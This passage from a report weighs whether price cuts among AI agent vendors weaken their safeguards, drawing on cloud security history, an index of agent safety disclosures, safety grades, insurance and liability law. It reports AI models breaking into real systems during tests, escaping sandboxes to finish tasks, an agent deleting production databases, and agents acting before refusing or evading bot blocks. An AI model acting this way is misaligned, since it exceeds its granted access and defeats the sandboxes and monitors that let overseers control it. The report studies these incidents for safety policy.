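Suppose, as an invented example, that each organisation with the log has a one-in-ten chance of spotting such an intrusion, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of the 22 spots it is 10 percent if only one has the log and 90 percent if they all do. An organisation deciding whether to buy the licence has little reason to count the benefit to the other 21, so too few will buy it.

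The Cyber Safety Review Board wrote that charging for security logs "should stop". Microsoft, which the Board said had charged for them "until recently", had by then expanded its free logging. It did so after a public security failure that affected the highest levels of government. Price competition may have played some part, but the timing suggests that Microsoft was responding to the failure.

### A hidden weakness at a profitable company

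The logs affected how quickly customers could discover the intrusion, but the intrusion itself resulted from Microsoft's security, which the Cyber Safety Review Board judged inadequate. Microsoft had planned to retire the stolen key in March 2021, but after a large outage that year it stopped replacing such keys by hand. It had not finished building a system to replace them automatically, so the old key still worked two years later.

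Customers notice an outage within minutes, but an old key doesn't affect them until someone steals it, so a company that wants to avoid complaints will be tempted to put reliability ahead of replacing keys. English hospitals in the 1990s similarly shortened their queues while heart-attack care got worse. The Board also advised Microsoft to consider delaying new features until security had improved, so that the two would not compete for resources, but it didn't identify low prices as a cause.

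Microsoft's rivals had stronger protection against this kind of attack. Google had redesigned its system to record the credentials it issues, which lets it reject forgeries, and it replaces keys automatically where possible. AWS gives each customer's users separate keys and limits each signature to a specific request. The Board links such improvements to a 2009 hacking campaign that hit more than two dozen companies, including Google. Cloud prices fell during much of the period that followed, but companies still paid to rebuild systems that their customers rarely see.

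The profit figures don't fit the expectation that thin margins produce weak security. Google had security controls that Microsoft lacked, even though Google's cloud business was less profitable. According to the CMA, the Microsoft division that includes its Azure cloud had operating margins between 40 and 60 percent for eight years. Google's cloud business lost 74 cents for every dollar of sales in 2018 and made its first annual profit in 2023.

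This comparison covers only a few companies and one part of security. The Microsoft division sells other software besides Azure, and the email service that the hackers entered is a separate business. Google's parent company could pay for security out of its advertising profits, and Google needed secure logins for its other products anyway. The comparison still shows that a high margin doesn't guarantee investment in hidden protection, and that a business can lose money for years without neglecting that protection if its owner is rich and has its own reasons to invest in it.

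### No measure of security against price

No public dataset appears to compare cloud providers' prices with their security spending or security failures. Amazon reported $108.5 billion of spending on "technology and infrastructure" in 2025 but gave no separate figure for security. Counting incidents wouldn't show whether price cuts weakened security either. A cloud with twice as many customers offers attackers more to steal, and customers who keep better logs discover more break-ins. The number of known incidents could therefore rise even as each customer became safer.

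The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended a partial remedy: CISA should check every year which security practices the major providers follow and publish the results, naming any company that refuses to answer. Researchers could then see whether protection changes after a price war. For now, the evidence from cloud computing shows that prices and some kinds of protection can improve together, but not how much better protection would have been if prices had stayed higher.

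The improvements also have explanations largely unrelated to price, such as scale. The CMA found that larger providers have lower average costs. Much security work costs about the same however many customers it protects. A security team costing $100 million a year would have equaled 2.2 percent of AWS's sales in 2014 but less than 0.1 percent in 2025, when sales reached $128.7 billion. Low prices may have helped indirectly by attracting the customers who made this scale possible.

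Large customers may also have insisted on better protection. By 2014, according to Mangalindan, more than 800 agencies and 3,000 academic institutions used AWS. A customer paying less than a dollar a month can't demand a security review, but it benefits if the provider strengthens a shared system to satisfy a government department. It doesn't benefit if the provider meets the department's demands with a separate licence, as Microsoft did with G5.

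Fear of losing customers is a less convincing explanation. The CMA found that fewer than 1 percent of cloud customers switch provider each year, partly because of fees for moving data out and the work of adapting software to another cloud. Microsoft's share of the infrastructure market in the UK and the European Economic Area grew between 2020 and 2024, a period that includes the email intrusion. In the earlier reputation example, a vendor needed a margin of 4 cents per task to stay honest if discovery would drive away all its customers. If only 1 percent would leave, it would need $4 per task.

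The lack of switching also limits what we can learn from the cloud about fierce competition. The CMA concluded that competition in the British market is not working well and that AWS and Microsoft have significant market power. Much of the cloud's later security record therefore comes from companies under little pressure to cut their margins.

### Where agents differ from rented computers

Unlike a cloud computer, which runs the software its customer puts on it, an agent chooses many of its own steps. Suppose the online shop asks an agent to share some product photos with a supplier, and the agent tries to make public a folder that also contains invoices. AWS blocks this by default, but an agent with permission to change that setting could still do it. The cloud's division of duties would then assign the mistake to the shop, even though nobody there decided to publish the invoices. That division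 was designed for storage, and it gives little guidance on how to share the blame when the model chose the action, the vendor decided that it needed no approval, and the shop granted the permission.

Free defaults are also harder to provide for agents. Encryption works the same way whatever a file contains, so one setting can serve both a hospital and a hobbyist. A monitor has to check each action against what the particular user wanted, so no single setting works for everyone. One well-designed sandbox boundary can serve many customers, much like the cloud's free protections, so the cloud record is most encouraging for sandboxes.

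Agent monitoring has more in common with Microsoft's logs. Vendors can sell it as an extra, as AWS does with its rule checks, and one customer's discovery of an attack can protect others that use the same model. Many agent builders also leave customers to set up guardrails. If only the most cautious customers pay for monitoring, an attack that works on everyone may go unnoticed for longer.

Agent vendors are also younger. AWS had been in business for eight years when the 2014 price war began, and the industry had already learned from the 2009 attacks that hackers would target login systems. Many agent vendors faced the price cuts of 2026 within a few years of launching their first product, with much less experience of how their systems fail.

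Many agent vendors have no profits to absorb a price war. AWS's margin fell by 15 percentage points in 2014 but remained positive. After the same fall, a vendor that started with a 5 percent margin would lose 10 cents on every dollar of sales. A large technology company can cover such losses from its other businesses, as Google's parent did, but an independent vendor depends on its investors. AWS also owned its machines and could cut its costs by running them more efficiently, whereas a vendor that buys its model has less control over its costs.

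AWS also rebuilt its margin within about a year, helped by fast growth and by customers who found it hard to leave. Agent vendors that serve developers, who switch easily, may wait much longer for their margins to recover. Vendors of business agents have a better chance of repeating AWS's recovery.

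## What agent vendors disclose about their safeguards

Cloud providers publish their prices but very little that would let outsiders track their security from year to year. The record for agents is slightly better because Staufer and colleagues compiled an Index of what vendors had documented about their safeguards just before the 2026 price cuts. The Index was published in February 2026 and uses public information up to December 31, 2025, so it provides a baseline for the price war but can't show its effects.

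### An inventory of thirty agents

Seven specialists filled in 45 fields for each of 30 agents, using documentation, websites, demonstrations and company policies. They opened accounts where they could, but they didn't attack the agents or test how well any safeguard worked. Eight of the fields concern safety: guardrails (limits built into an agent, such as restricted permissions or defences against prompt injection), sandboxing, the risks a vendor evaluated, its internal results, outside testing, benchmark scores, bug reporting programmes and known incidents. The specialists found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries.

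| Finding | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Sandboxing documented | 9 |
| No guardrails documented | 9 |
| No usage monitoring, or only notices about rate limits | 12 |
| Detailed record of the agent's actions available to users | 10 |
| Documented way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| System card specific to the agent | 4 |
| No internal safety results disclosed | 25 |
| No information on outside testing | 23 |
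| Capability benchmarks reported | 9 |

Even among the 13 agents with the most autonomy, only four disclose any safety evaluation of the agent itself, according to the AI Agent Index.

The figure for usage monitoring is weaker evidence about security than it looks. For Claude Code, the entry is that users can see how much context (the text the model is working from) the agent has used, which would not help a customer detect an attack. Records of agents' actions are closer to security monitoring. Ten agents provide detailed records and six provide summaries, but for many enterprise agents the public documents don't make clear whether a deployer can inspect individual runs. There is no separate field for monitoring on the vendor's own servers, which economic theory and the hospital evidence suggest is the most exposed to price pressure.

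Some of the 135 gaps are also harmless. The AI Agent Index's *Kimi OK Computer* page, on an agent from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has seven empty safety fields. One of these, "known incidents", is empty because the specialists found none. The only filled field, benchmark performance, mentions product demonstrations. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight fields, but its "known incidents" field is filled because a cyber espionage campaign used it, so involvement in an attack can increase an agent's number of filled fields.

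### Chat, browser and enterprise agents

The amount of safety documentation varies by product type. Staufer and colleagues found no information for 44 percent of safety entries for chat agents, 60 percent for browser agents and 66 percent for enterprise agents.

The 12 chat agents include the best-known products of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Many work in turns, so the user sees a result before giving the next instruction. Coding tools such as Claude Code request approval before editing files or running commands. The five browser agents click and type on websites with much less supervision. Some stop for approval only at risky steps such as logging in or paying. Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, proceeds without approval once the user has given it a task.

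A business designs an enterprise agent by choosing what triggers it, which tools it may use and which actions need approval. Once deployed, the agent may run with nobody watching whenever an email arrives or a database changes. Zapier, Salesforce and OpenAI's AgentKit offer guardrails as optional modules and publish little about built-in protection. For seven of the 13 enterprise agents, vendors describe ways for customers to set up guardrails but don't describe any sandboxing.

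HubSpot's Breeze requires approval for actions by default, but the customer building the agent can change that. Suppose an online shop builds an agent to answer complaints and keeps approval switched on for refunds. If the shop later sets the agent to start automatically whenever a complaint arrives, the agent can work in the background and issue refunds without approval, even though HubSpot hasn't removed a safeguard or changed its spending on safeguards.

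OpenAI documents a sandbox for Codex but leaves guardrails optional in AgentKit, so a vendor's resources don't fully determine which safeguards it builds in. Customers connect an agent builder such as AgentKit to systems the vendor has never seen, so the vendor can't know in advance which actions are dangerous there. An enterprise agent may also need less containment than a coding agent. Breeze's documents describe no sandbox, but it works mainly with a company's internal databases and tools, which limits the damage it can do elsewhere.

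Agents of all three types offered outsiders little protection. For 21 of the 30 agents, the specialists found no default practice of telling people they are dealing with an AI. Six agents present themselves to websites as ordinary Chrome browsers, and only ChatGPT Agent signs its requests so that a website can verify where they came from. Browser Use advertises that its agent can get past systems that block bots. This pattern resembles the emissions tests, where customers preferred leniency and stations supplied it. But the pattern already existed at the end of 2025, so the 2026 price cuts can't have caused it.

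### Do cheaper agents document less?

If price competition had already eroded safeguards by the end of 2025, cheaper agents might document fewer of them. The AI Agent Index records prices, so we can in principle compare them with the safeguards documented. The table uses the Kimi page and the Index's *Comet* and *Claude Code* pages, with Kimi's prices converted at 7 yuan to the dollar.

| Agent | Monthly price | Safety fields with information | Sandbox documented |
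|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi OK Computer | $7 to $28, after free trials | 1 of 8 | No |
| Comet | Free to $200, agent mode from $20 | 4 of 8 | No |
| Claude Code | $20 to $200 | 8 of 8 | Yes |

Kimi has the lowest subscription prices and its page has the fewest fields filled in, as the erosion claim would predict. But Claude Code's page has four more fields filled in than Comet's, a larger gap than the three fields between Comet and Kimi. Claude Code and Comet cost the same, so something other than subscription price must explain the gap between them.

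Kimi may not even be the cheapest per task. Its plans allow 10, 20 or 40 uses of the agent a month, so each use costs about 70 cents if the agent is the only reason to subscribe. A developer who ran 100 tasks a month on Claude Code's $20 plan would pay 20 cents for each. Most subscriptions set no fixed number of tasks, so calculating a price per task from the recorded prices requires knowing how much people use the product.

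Adding the other 27 agents wouldn't settle the matter. Suppose a researcher split the 30 agents into a cheaper half and a more expensive half, and found three of the nine agents with a documented sandbox in the cheaper half and six in the more expensive half. The more expensive agents would seem twice as likely to have one. But if price made no difference, a gap at least that wide would still occur by chance about 43 percent of the time. For a split of two and seven, the figure is 11 percent. Only a split of one and eight or wider, which would occur 1.4 percent of the time, would be hard to attribute to chance. Comparing only agents of the same type would be fairer, but there are only five browser agents.

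Differences between types of agents could also hide a real effect of price or create a false one. If enterprise agents cost more per user than chat agents, as seems likely, a comparison of all 30 agents would make expensive ones look worse documented. That gap would reflect how enterprise agents work and who configures them, and wouldn't mean that low prices are good for safety.

Company size has a similar effect. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft reported most consistently on safety. They can spread the cost of writing safety documents over millions of customers and can afford low prices. A small vendor that matched those prices might cut its safeguards, but the large companies' thorough documents could still make cheap agents look well protected on average. Disclosure also varies by country. Only one of the five agents from companies incorporated in China had a documented safety framework,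 though the others may follow one without publishing it.

### Disclosure and spending

A vendor can change what it spends on safeguards without changing what it discloses. For example, a vendor might state on its website that "automated systems monitor agent activity", then cut its prices and go from checking every action to checking 40 percent of them. The statement would still be true, and the vendor's entry in an index would stay the same. The entry also wouldn't show a harmless saving, such as Anthropic's switch to cheaper classifiers.

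Missing information doesn't prove that a safeguard is missing. The specialists wrote "none found" when they found no public information and "none" only when they could confirm that a feature didn't exist. They gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries, but only 23 percent responded at all, and only four of the 30 entries drew substantive comments. Some vendors may have good safeguards that they prefer not to describe, since a detailed account of a monitoring system also helps people evade it.

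Filled entries can also lack detail; they average 14 words. HubSpot reports that an outside company tested whether attackers could break into Breeze, but gives neither the method nor the results. Claude Code's sandbox counted as documented at the end of 2025, but it protected only users who switched it on with a command.

The Index can't show a trend either, because the 2025 edition covers fewer products than the 2024 edition and chose them by different rules. Only nine fields stayed the same, according to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page. In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Staufer describes a "widening gap" between the pace of deployment and the pace of safety evaluation, which may be right but needs evidence from elsewhere. Repeating the 2025 edition with the same fields and products would be much more useful for judging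 the effect of price competition than redesigning it again.

### System cards and the price cuts

A system card is a document in which a company reports how it tested a model or product and what it found. Staufer and colleagues list four agents as having their own card: ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. That count may be too high. Claude Code's entry relies on the card for the model Opus 4.5, which includes a section on the misuse of agents. In a case study in the same paper, they count only ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use as having a dedicated card.

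System cards are better evidence about models than about deployment safeguards. OpenAI tested ChatGPT Agent for breaches of OpenAI's usage policy, invented facts, unfairness, help with weapons, hacking ability, autonomy, and resistance to jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its rules. None of these tests measures what share of the agent's actions anyone checks once customers are using it.

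Companies usually publish a card when they release a model, so a price cut on an existing model usually comes with no new card to compare with the old one, though such cuts would be the best tests of whether lower prices weaken safeguards. Moyo (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 costs amid AI price war* that Luna's 80 percent cut took effect immediately for developers and in Codex and ChatGPT Work. Running the same prompt injection attacks on Luna in Codex shortly before and after July 30 could have shown whether more of them succeeded after the cut.

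Nobody appears to have published such a test. It would have detected only the safeguards that block an action immediately. An outside tester would not have noticed if OpenAI had started reviewing fewer finished sessions.

Documents for an older model and its cheaper replacement can be compared, but the model has changed along with the price, so a difference in safeguards may not be due to price. Opus 5.5's better resistance to prompt injection, for example, may come from training, which Anthropic pays for once, and is little evidence about the checks it pays for on every task. Anthropic's decision in August to stop charging most subscribers for auto mode's classifier is more relevant, because it added to the company's costs just as prices were falling. That is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the claim that price competition erodes investment in safeguards.

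The safeguards on a provider's cheap and expensive models are hard to compare because the models need different protection. In its engineering account of how it contains its agents, Anthropic explains that weaker models are more likely to misread a situation, while stronger ones are better at finding ways around restrictions. If an expensive model has more safeguards, that may be because it is more dangerous. Many safeguards are also part of the agent product, not the model. Claude Code's default model depends on the customer's subscription, but a customer who switches to a cheaper model still has the same sandbox and permission prompts available.

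Standard tests could make these comparisons easier. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for harmful capabilities, has reports on 78 models. Gray Swan keeps the test questions private so that developers can't train on them. In one test, attackers try to get help with chemical weapons. A single attempt succeeds 5.7 percent of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4 percent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra.

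Astra's price fell by 20 percent when version 6.2 came out. Comparing that version with GPT-6 Astra would show whether resistance to misuse changed at the same time, but not why, since the model changed too. The tracker is more useful for ruling out an effect of price cuts. If a provider's models kept resisting attacks equally well through several rounds of cuts, it would be hard to argue that the cuts had weakened that kind of protection. That result still wouldn't show whether sandboxes, logs or human review had changed.

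### Newer rankings

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with AI risk, graded nine companies in July for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The table lists these grades alongside comparable ones from the winter 2025 edition and shows which companies answered the institute's survey, as reported in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

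| Company | Winter 2025 | July 2026 | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | D− | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | No |
| xAI | D | F | No |
| DeepSeek | D | F | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | No |

Of the eight companies graded twice, four did worse the second time and one did better. DeepSeek's record fits the idea that price competition erodes safeguards, because its grade fell from D to F while it cut the price of its main model by 75 percent. OpenAI's grade also fell, but its record doesn't fit that idea, because in the same period it launched a model at twice the price of the one before. The grades came out before the American price cuts that began on July 30, so only a later edition can cover the main part of the price war.

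The grades also reflect both safeguards and disclosure. Seven reviewers scored 37 indicators, mostly from public policies, research and company disclosures, and ten of the indicators concern information sharing. The four companies that did not respond to the survey received the four lowest scores. They may have weaker safeguards, or they may have told the reviewers less.

Tests of behaviour don't depend on what a company chooses to publish. In December the evaluation company Arena released its first safety ranking of agents, covering 15 open-weight models. According to *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Arena took 735 dangerous requests from real conversations, including requests for help with fraud, hacking and invading people's privacy. It gave each request to each model five times in a sandbox without internet access, and another model judged whether the agent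 had helped.

The agents helped in about 15 percent of runs on average. The rate was 3.6 percent for Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, and 44.2 percent for M3.1 Flash, from the Chinese company MiniMax. Open-weight models are generally much cheaper to use than closed ones, so a twelvefold difference among them suggests that a low price doesn't determine how a model behaves. Arena hasn't yet tested closed models in the same way. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) covers a wider comparison and reports that open-weight models fared worst as agents.

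If that finding holds up, price competition could make the average task less well protected without any vendor cutting its safeguards. A business that moves work from an expensive closed model to a cheap open-weight one may get an agent that refuses fewer dangerous requests. If it runs the model on its own computers, it also loses any monitoring that the closed model's provider carried out. An index that tracks vendors one by one would not show this shift unless it also recorded how much work each product handled.

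Arena's results also show that monitoring has to cover an agent's actions as well as its final message. When an agent started by using a tool, it went on to help in 26.9 percent of runs, compared with 2.1 percent when it started by writing a reply. In 29.5 percent of cases, the agent took an action before refusing, and a monitor that read only the final message would record a refusal. Checking each action before it runs, as Claude Code's auto mode does for most actions, costs more but can stop the agent in time.

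### When test environments leaked

The best-documented isolation failures of 2026 happened inside AI companies. On July 16 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, reported detecting an autonomous cyberattack on its systems. Days later OpenAI disclosed that its models had carried out the attack (Hiscott and Hendrycks, AI Safety Newsletter, *AISN #78*, 2026). Anthropic then disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic explains that it had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

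Anthropic blames that misconfiguration, along with models that pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Neither cause is a budget cut, though a lack of staff or time can cause a configuration error, and outsiders can't tell whether it did here. The tests were internal, with no customer and no price per task, so price competition could have affected them only indirectly, by tightening the company's overall budget or adding to the pressure to move fast.

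The incidents are more useful as a warning that a company can document its safeguards thoroughly and still make serious mistakes. Anthropic had the highest grade in the July ranking, and its coding agent had the fullest entry among the 30 agents, yet its test environments leaked. Its engineering account also mentions a different kind of sandbox failure, in which Claude models escaped to complete a task. Counting incidents misleads in the opposite direction, because a company that investigates and publishes its failures will look worse than one that keeps quiet.

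In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the AI risk researcher Cotra (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported responding by slowing their reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, to improve safety. They did this in the same months that they were cutting prices. As with Microsoft's free security logs, the change followed a public failure. It affected training, not the safeguards around customers' agents, but it shows that a well-funded company can give up some speed for safety during a price war.

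### The missing studies

The first *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025, said that direct studies of investment in AI safety were lacking. The 2026 edition gives the example of a developer that delays a release for testing and loses customers. This explains how competition could do harm, but it doesn't measure how often this happens or how much safety work is lost.

None of the 45 fields in Staufer and colleagues' index records what a vendor spends on safeguards or how many people work on them, and spending isn't one of the six categories in the Future of Life Institute's index. Companies disclose their efforts in fragments, such as the 1,700 hours that one team spent attacking Anthropic's classifiers. That figure describes a single project, so it can't be compared with the previous year's effort, a rival's effort or the number of tasks the classifiers protect.

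Cotra sees a more basic problem, that companies don't make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could prove or disprove. She is writing about the danger of losing control of AI, which people don't yet agree on how to measure. Such claims should be easier to make about deployment safeguards, because a vendor can count the actions it checks and the planted attacks it catches.

Spending by deployers is also hard to see. Many buy extra protection from specialist companies, and Agent Security Index's *State of AI Agent Security Tools, October 2026* (2026), an online directory, lists 83 security tools. Of the 62 that aren't purely open source, 38 have no public price, so even a researcher who knew which tools a business used often couldn't work out what it paid. The directory also records acquisitions of 23 of the tools, 14 of them first dated to 2026. When an agent vendor buys a security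 company and includes its tool in the basic product, the deployer spends less on security but is no less protected.

Testing directly whether price competition erodes safeguards would require the price, margin and level of protection for the same product at two dates. Prices are public but margins mostly aren't, though a price cut to an existing model such as Luna comes close to a natural experiment, because OpenAI's reported savings explain only part of the cut. Data on the level of protection are missing, and vendors could supply them without revealing how their defences work.

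OpenAI's breakdown of 10,000 Codex actions, 720 of which went to the automated reviewer, is close to the kind of figure needed to check whether price cuts weaken safeguards. If OpenAI published the same breakdown after each price cut, a fall from 720 to 300 might mean that it was cutting reviews to save money, or that a better sandbox had made many of them unnecessary. To tell which, OpenAI would also have to plant the same harmful actions before and after each price cut, inside and outside the sandbox, and report how many got through.

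## What can keep safeguards in place when prices fall

A vendor whose margin has shrunk will keep its safeguards if cutting them would drive away customers, raise its insurance premium, expose it to damages or break the law. These four pressures influence how the vendor saves money, but they don't stop rivals from cutting prices or restore anyone's margin. An agreement among rivals could do both, which is why competition law restricts such agreements.

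### What business buyers ask for

Before a business buys an agent, its security staff may send the vendor a questionnaire about matters such as encryption and access to data. Vendors can answer many of these questions with certificates. For SOC 2, an auditor reports on whether a company's controls protect its systems and its customers' data. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, covers tasks such as assessing risks and assigning responsibility for them. Neither measures how often an agent obeys an instruction planted by an attacker. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, argues that older frameworks don't address what an agent can access, what it can do or who is accountable for its mistakes.

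If the vendor of an online shop's refund agent stopped monitoring refunds to save money, it could probably keep both certificates, because the shop's data would be as well encrypted as before.

AIUC-1, a newer certificate from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), does test how agents behave. ElevenLabs, a certified vendor of voice agents, says certification involves 51 requirements and thousands of simulated attacks, and reports that its own agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, the assessment also covers monitoring, unauthorised tool calls and human review of flagged outputs.

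Testers attack certified agents again every quarter, and the Cloud Security Alliance lets vendors display the certificate in a registry that buyers can consult. Repeated testing matters in a price war because a vendor might pass once and cut its safeguards later. In the earlier reputation example, a vendor needed a margin of 4 cents per task to stay honest because customers had only a 0.5 percent chance each month of discovering that it had skimped on safeguards. If each quarterly test had a 30 percent chance of exposing the skimping, the monthly chance would be about 11 percent, and a margin of about 0.2 cents would be enough, provided customers then left.

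Simulated attacks show whether a safeguard blocks an action immediately, but they are less likely to show that a vendor has stopped reviewing finished sessions. The testers' incentives are also mixed. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* notes that AIUC both runs the standard and sells insurance based on it. Easy tests would attract more vendors but also lead to more insurance claims.

Zeltser, a security executive, expects AIUC-1 to take several cycles to settle as auditors compete and buyers learn what to look for. But competition could also make auditors more lenient. Vehicle testing stations with more rivals passed more cars, and a vendor that chooses and pays its auditor has the same reason as a driver to prefer a lenient one.

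A deployer can use a contract to require things that certificates don't cover, such as session logs, notice before the vendor reduces monitoring, and compensation for failures. A bank can negotiate such terms, but a small shop usually has to accept the vendor's standard contract.

### Insurance that rewards care, and insurance that doesn't

In the example at the start, a vendor saved 5 cents per task by halving its safeguards but added 10 cents per task in expected losses. An insurer that covered the whole loss and noticed the cut would raise the premium by 10 cents per task, so the vendor would keep its safeguards. If the insurer didn't notice, the premium would stay the same and the vendor would keep the 5 cents. Insurance therefore protects safeguards only if insurers can measure them, and otherwise makes cutting them more attractive.

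Insurers' usual checklists are a poor measure of deployment safeguards. Erin Kenneally, who runs a company that supplies insurers with evidence about AI risk, examined 357 AI incidents reported between about April 2025 and March 2026. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) reports her finding that no standard cyber control would have helped in 329 of them. Patching software and checking users' identities can't establish that a refund issued by an authorised agent was correct. Kenneally's company would benefit if insurers wanted better evidence, but her point about authorised actions holds regardless.

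Many insurers are withdrawing cover. In January 2026, the organisation that drafts standard American policies introduced an optional exclusion for general liability insurance, which covers injury and damage to other people. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) explains that it excludes harm "arising out of" generative AI, defined broadly enough to include systems that produce text or code. By mid-2026, 2,369 records of such exclusions were in force across 49 states, though Kenneally cautions that an insurer may file an exclusion without applying it. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that no state-approved policy replaces the lost cover.

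Cyber insurance doesn't clearly fill the gap. It usually pays after a security event such as a break-in, but an agent can cause a loss while using permissions its owner gave it. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production databases of a company called PocketOS. *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Salangsang, 2026) uses the case to show how uncertain cover can be. The insurers MSIG, QBE and Beazley are revising their cyber policies to account for agents, according to *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Rooprai and Saini, 2026). The insurer AXA XL has described four kinds of AI loss, including a data breach and a faulty output that harms someone else, and says that each involves different policies. But *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (Hinton, 2026) notes that AXA XL doesn't specify which part of a company's insurance would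 cover each.

Armilla, Munich Re and AXA XL sell specialist insurance for risks such as AI errors, but Kenneally says these policies are usually narrow and their limits can be low relative to the risk. The insurance ElevenLabs obtained through AIUC-1 comes closest to rewarding safeguards, because it requires certification.

Insurance exclusions can encourage care, since a company has to pay for losses its insurance doesn't cover. That works only if the company knows it has lost cover, and Kenneally thinks most companies don't.

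### Who pays when an agent causes a loss

Liability can correct a problem that well-informed buyers can't. In the same example, halving the safeguards became profitable when outsiders bore most of the loss. If the law made the vendor pay for outsiders' losses too, the vendor would again have reason to keep its safeguards.

The law is far from settled, and experts quoted by Rooprai and Saini say companies are still working out who is liable for losses caused by AI. A customer who is harmed will often turn first to the business that deployed the system. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about discounted fares, and rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Although the chatbot was not an agent, a shop whose agent wrongly refuses refunds could expect similar treatment.

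The shop's contract with its vendor largely determines whether it can recover the money. Software contracts often cap the vendor's liability, for example at one year's fees. For a shop that buys 100,000 tasks a year at $1 each, that cap would be $100,000. At 6 cents a task, it would be $6,000, even if the agent can destroy the same database. Falling prices can therefore reduce the vendor's liability without anyone changing the contract.

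An EU directive adopted in 2024 makes software producers liable for harm from defective products, even if the victim can't prove negligence. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to put it into national law. It covers injuries and damage to private property or data, so it wouldn't help a shop whose business records an agent had deleted, or the person who lost a place on the gym's waiting list.

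De Cornière and Taylor calculate how large a fine should be when hackers breach a firm. In their model of two firms that sell competing products, the best fine is

*f* = (2Δ − *g*µ + *L*(3 + µ)) / 4.

As before, Δ is the firm's own damage from a breach, *L* is each customer's loss and µ is the share of informed buyers. The new term, *g*, is the compensation each customer receives. With the earlier numbers (Δ = *L* = 1, µ = 0.5) and no compensation (*g* = 0), the best fine is 1.375. The firm has half the market, so its customers lose 0.5 in total, and the best fine is almost three times that loss.

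A fine equal to customers' loss would raise the share of vulnerabilities the firms fix from 37 percent to 48 percent, but the efficient share is 60 percent. Reaching 60 percent would require a larger fine to offset the firms' reluctance to intensify price competition.

Firms funded by advertising don't charge their customers, so the best fine for them never exceeds the customers' total loss. If the fine equals that loss and is paid to the customers as compensation, it produces the efficient level of security.

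These fines are calculated for a regulator that catches every breach. If it catches one in four, the fine for price-competing firms has to be four times as large to have the same effect, 5.5 instead of 1.375. A vendor on the edge of bankruptcy can't pay a fine that size, so the threat is weakest for the companies a price war has hurt most. Fines can also backfire if most customers are well informed, because customers may take fewer precautions when they expect the firm to take more. In one of de Cornière and Taylor's examples, this effect is strong enough that a small fine increases the total damage.

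### Setting a floor

A minimum standard can protect safeguards even when cutting them would be profitable. Tsoy models a rule that requires every finished AI product to reach a minimum level of safety. Firms below the minimum add safety data until they comply, while firms already above it change nothing. The model provider never invests less than it did before the rule.

In the earlier example, the safety data behind each product fell from 100 to 87 when two more firms entered and pushed prices down. A floor of 100 would have prevented that fall without requiring more from the original two firms. If the firms do all the safety training themselves, Tsoy's formula implies that complying would raise each firm's combined cost of training and accidents by about 1 percent. A floor of 175, twice what the four firms would choose, would raise it by 25 percent. If the floor is too strict, firms may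 stop using the AI model.

Regulators could instead require the provider to do more safety training. Firms then do less of their own, so a modest requirement can reduce duplicated work but leaves the finished products as safe as before. The provider may not recover the full cost through its fees, and a strict requirement can drive it out of the market.

Subsidies avoid that danger. Tsoy suggests a regulator could subsidise the provider's safety training and recover part of the money by taxing the companies that benefit.

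Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement, which is more realistic for some agent safeguards than for others. An inspector can test a sandbox from outside, but would need to access a vendor's servers or regularly run tests with planted attacks to find out whether the vendor still checks every action.

### What current law requires

American state laws on advanced AI mostly regulate the companies that develop frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe the main duties listed in the first three rows of the table. The dates for the EU's AI Act come from the European Parliament's *AI Act*, a timeline updated in October 2026.

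| Law | Who has duties | Main duties | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 | Start of 2027 |
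| EU AI Act, transparency | Providers and deployers | Tell people when they are dealing with an AI, among other duties | August 2, 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Providers and deployers | Manage risks, keep logs, ensure human oversight | December 2, 2027 |
| EU AI Act, AI in regulated products | Mainly providers | Same high-risk rules | August 2, 2028 |

OpenAI and Anthropic have duties under the state laws because they develop frontier models. HubSpot doesn't take on those duties by building Breeze on OpenAI's models. Even for OpenAI, SB 53's framework concerns catastrophic risks, such as incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It doesn't set a minimum share of Codex actions that OpenAI must check.

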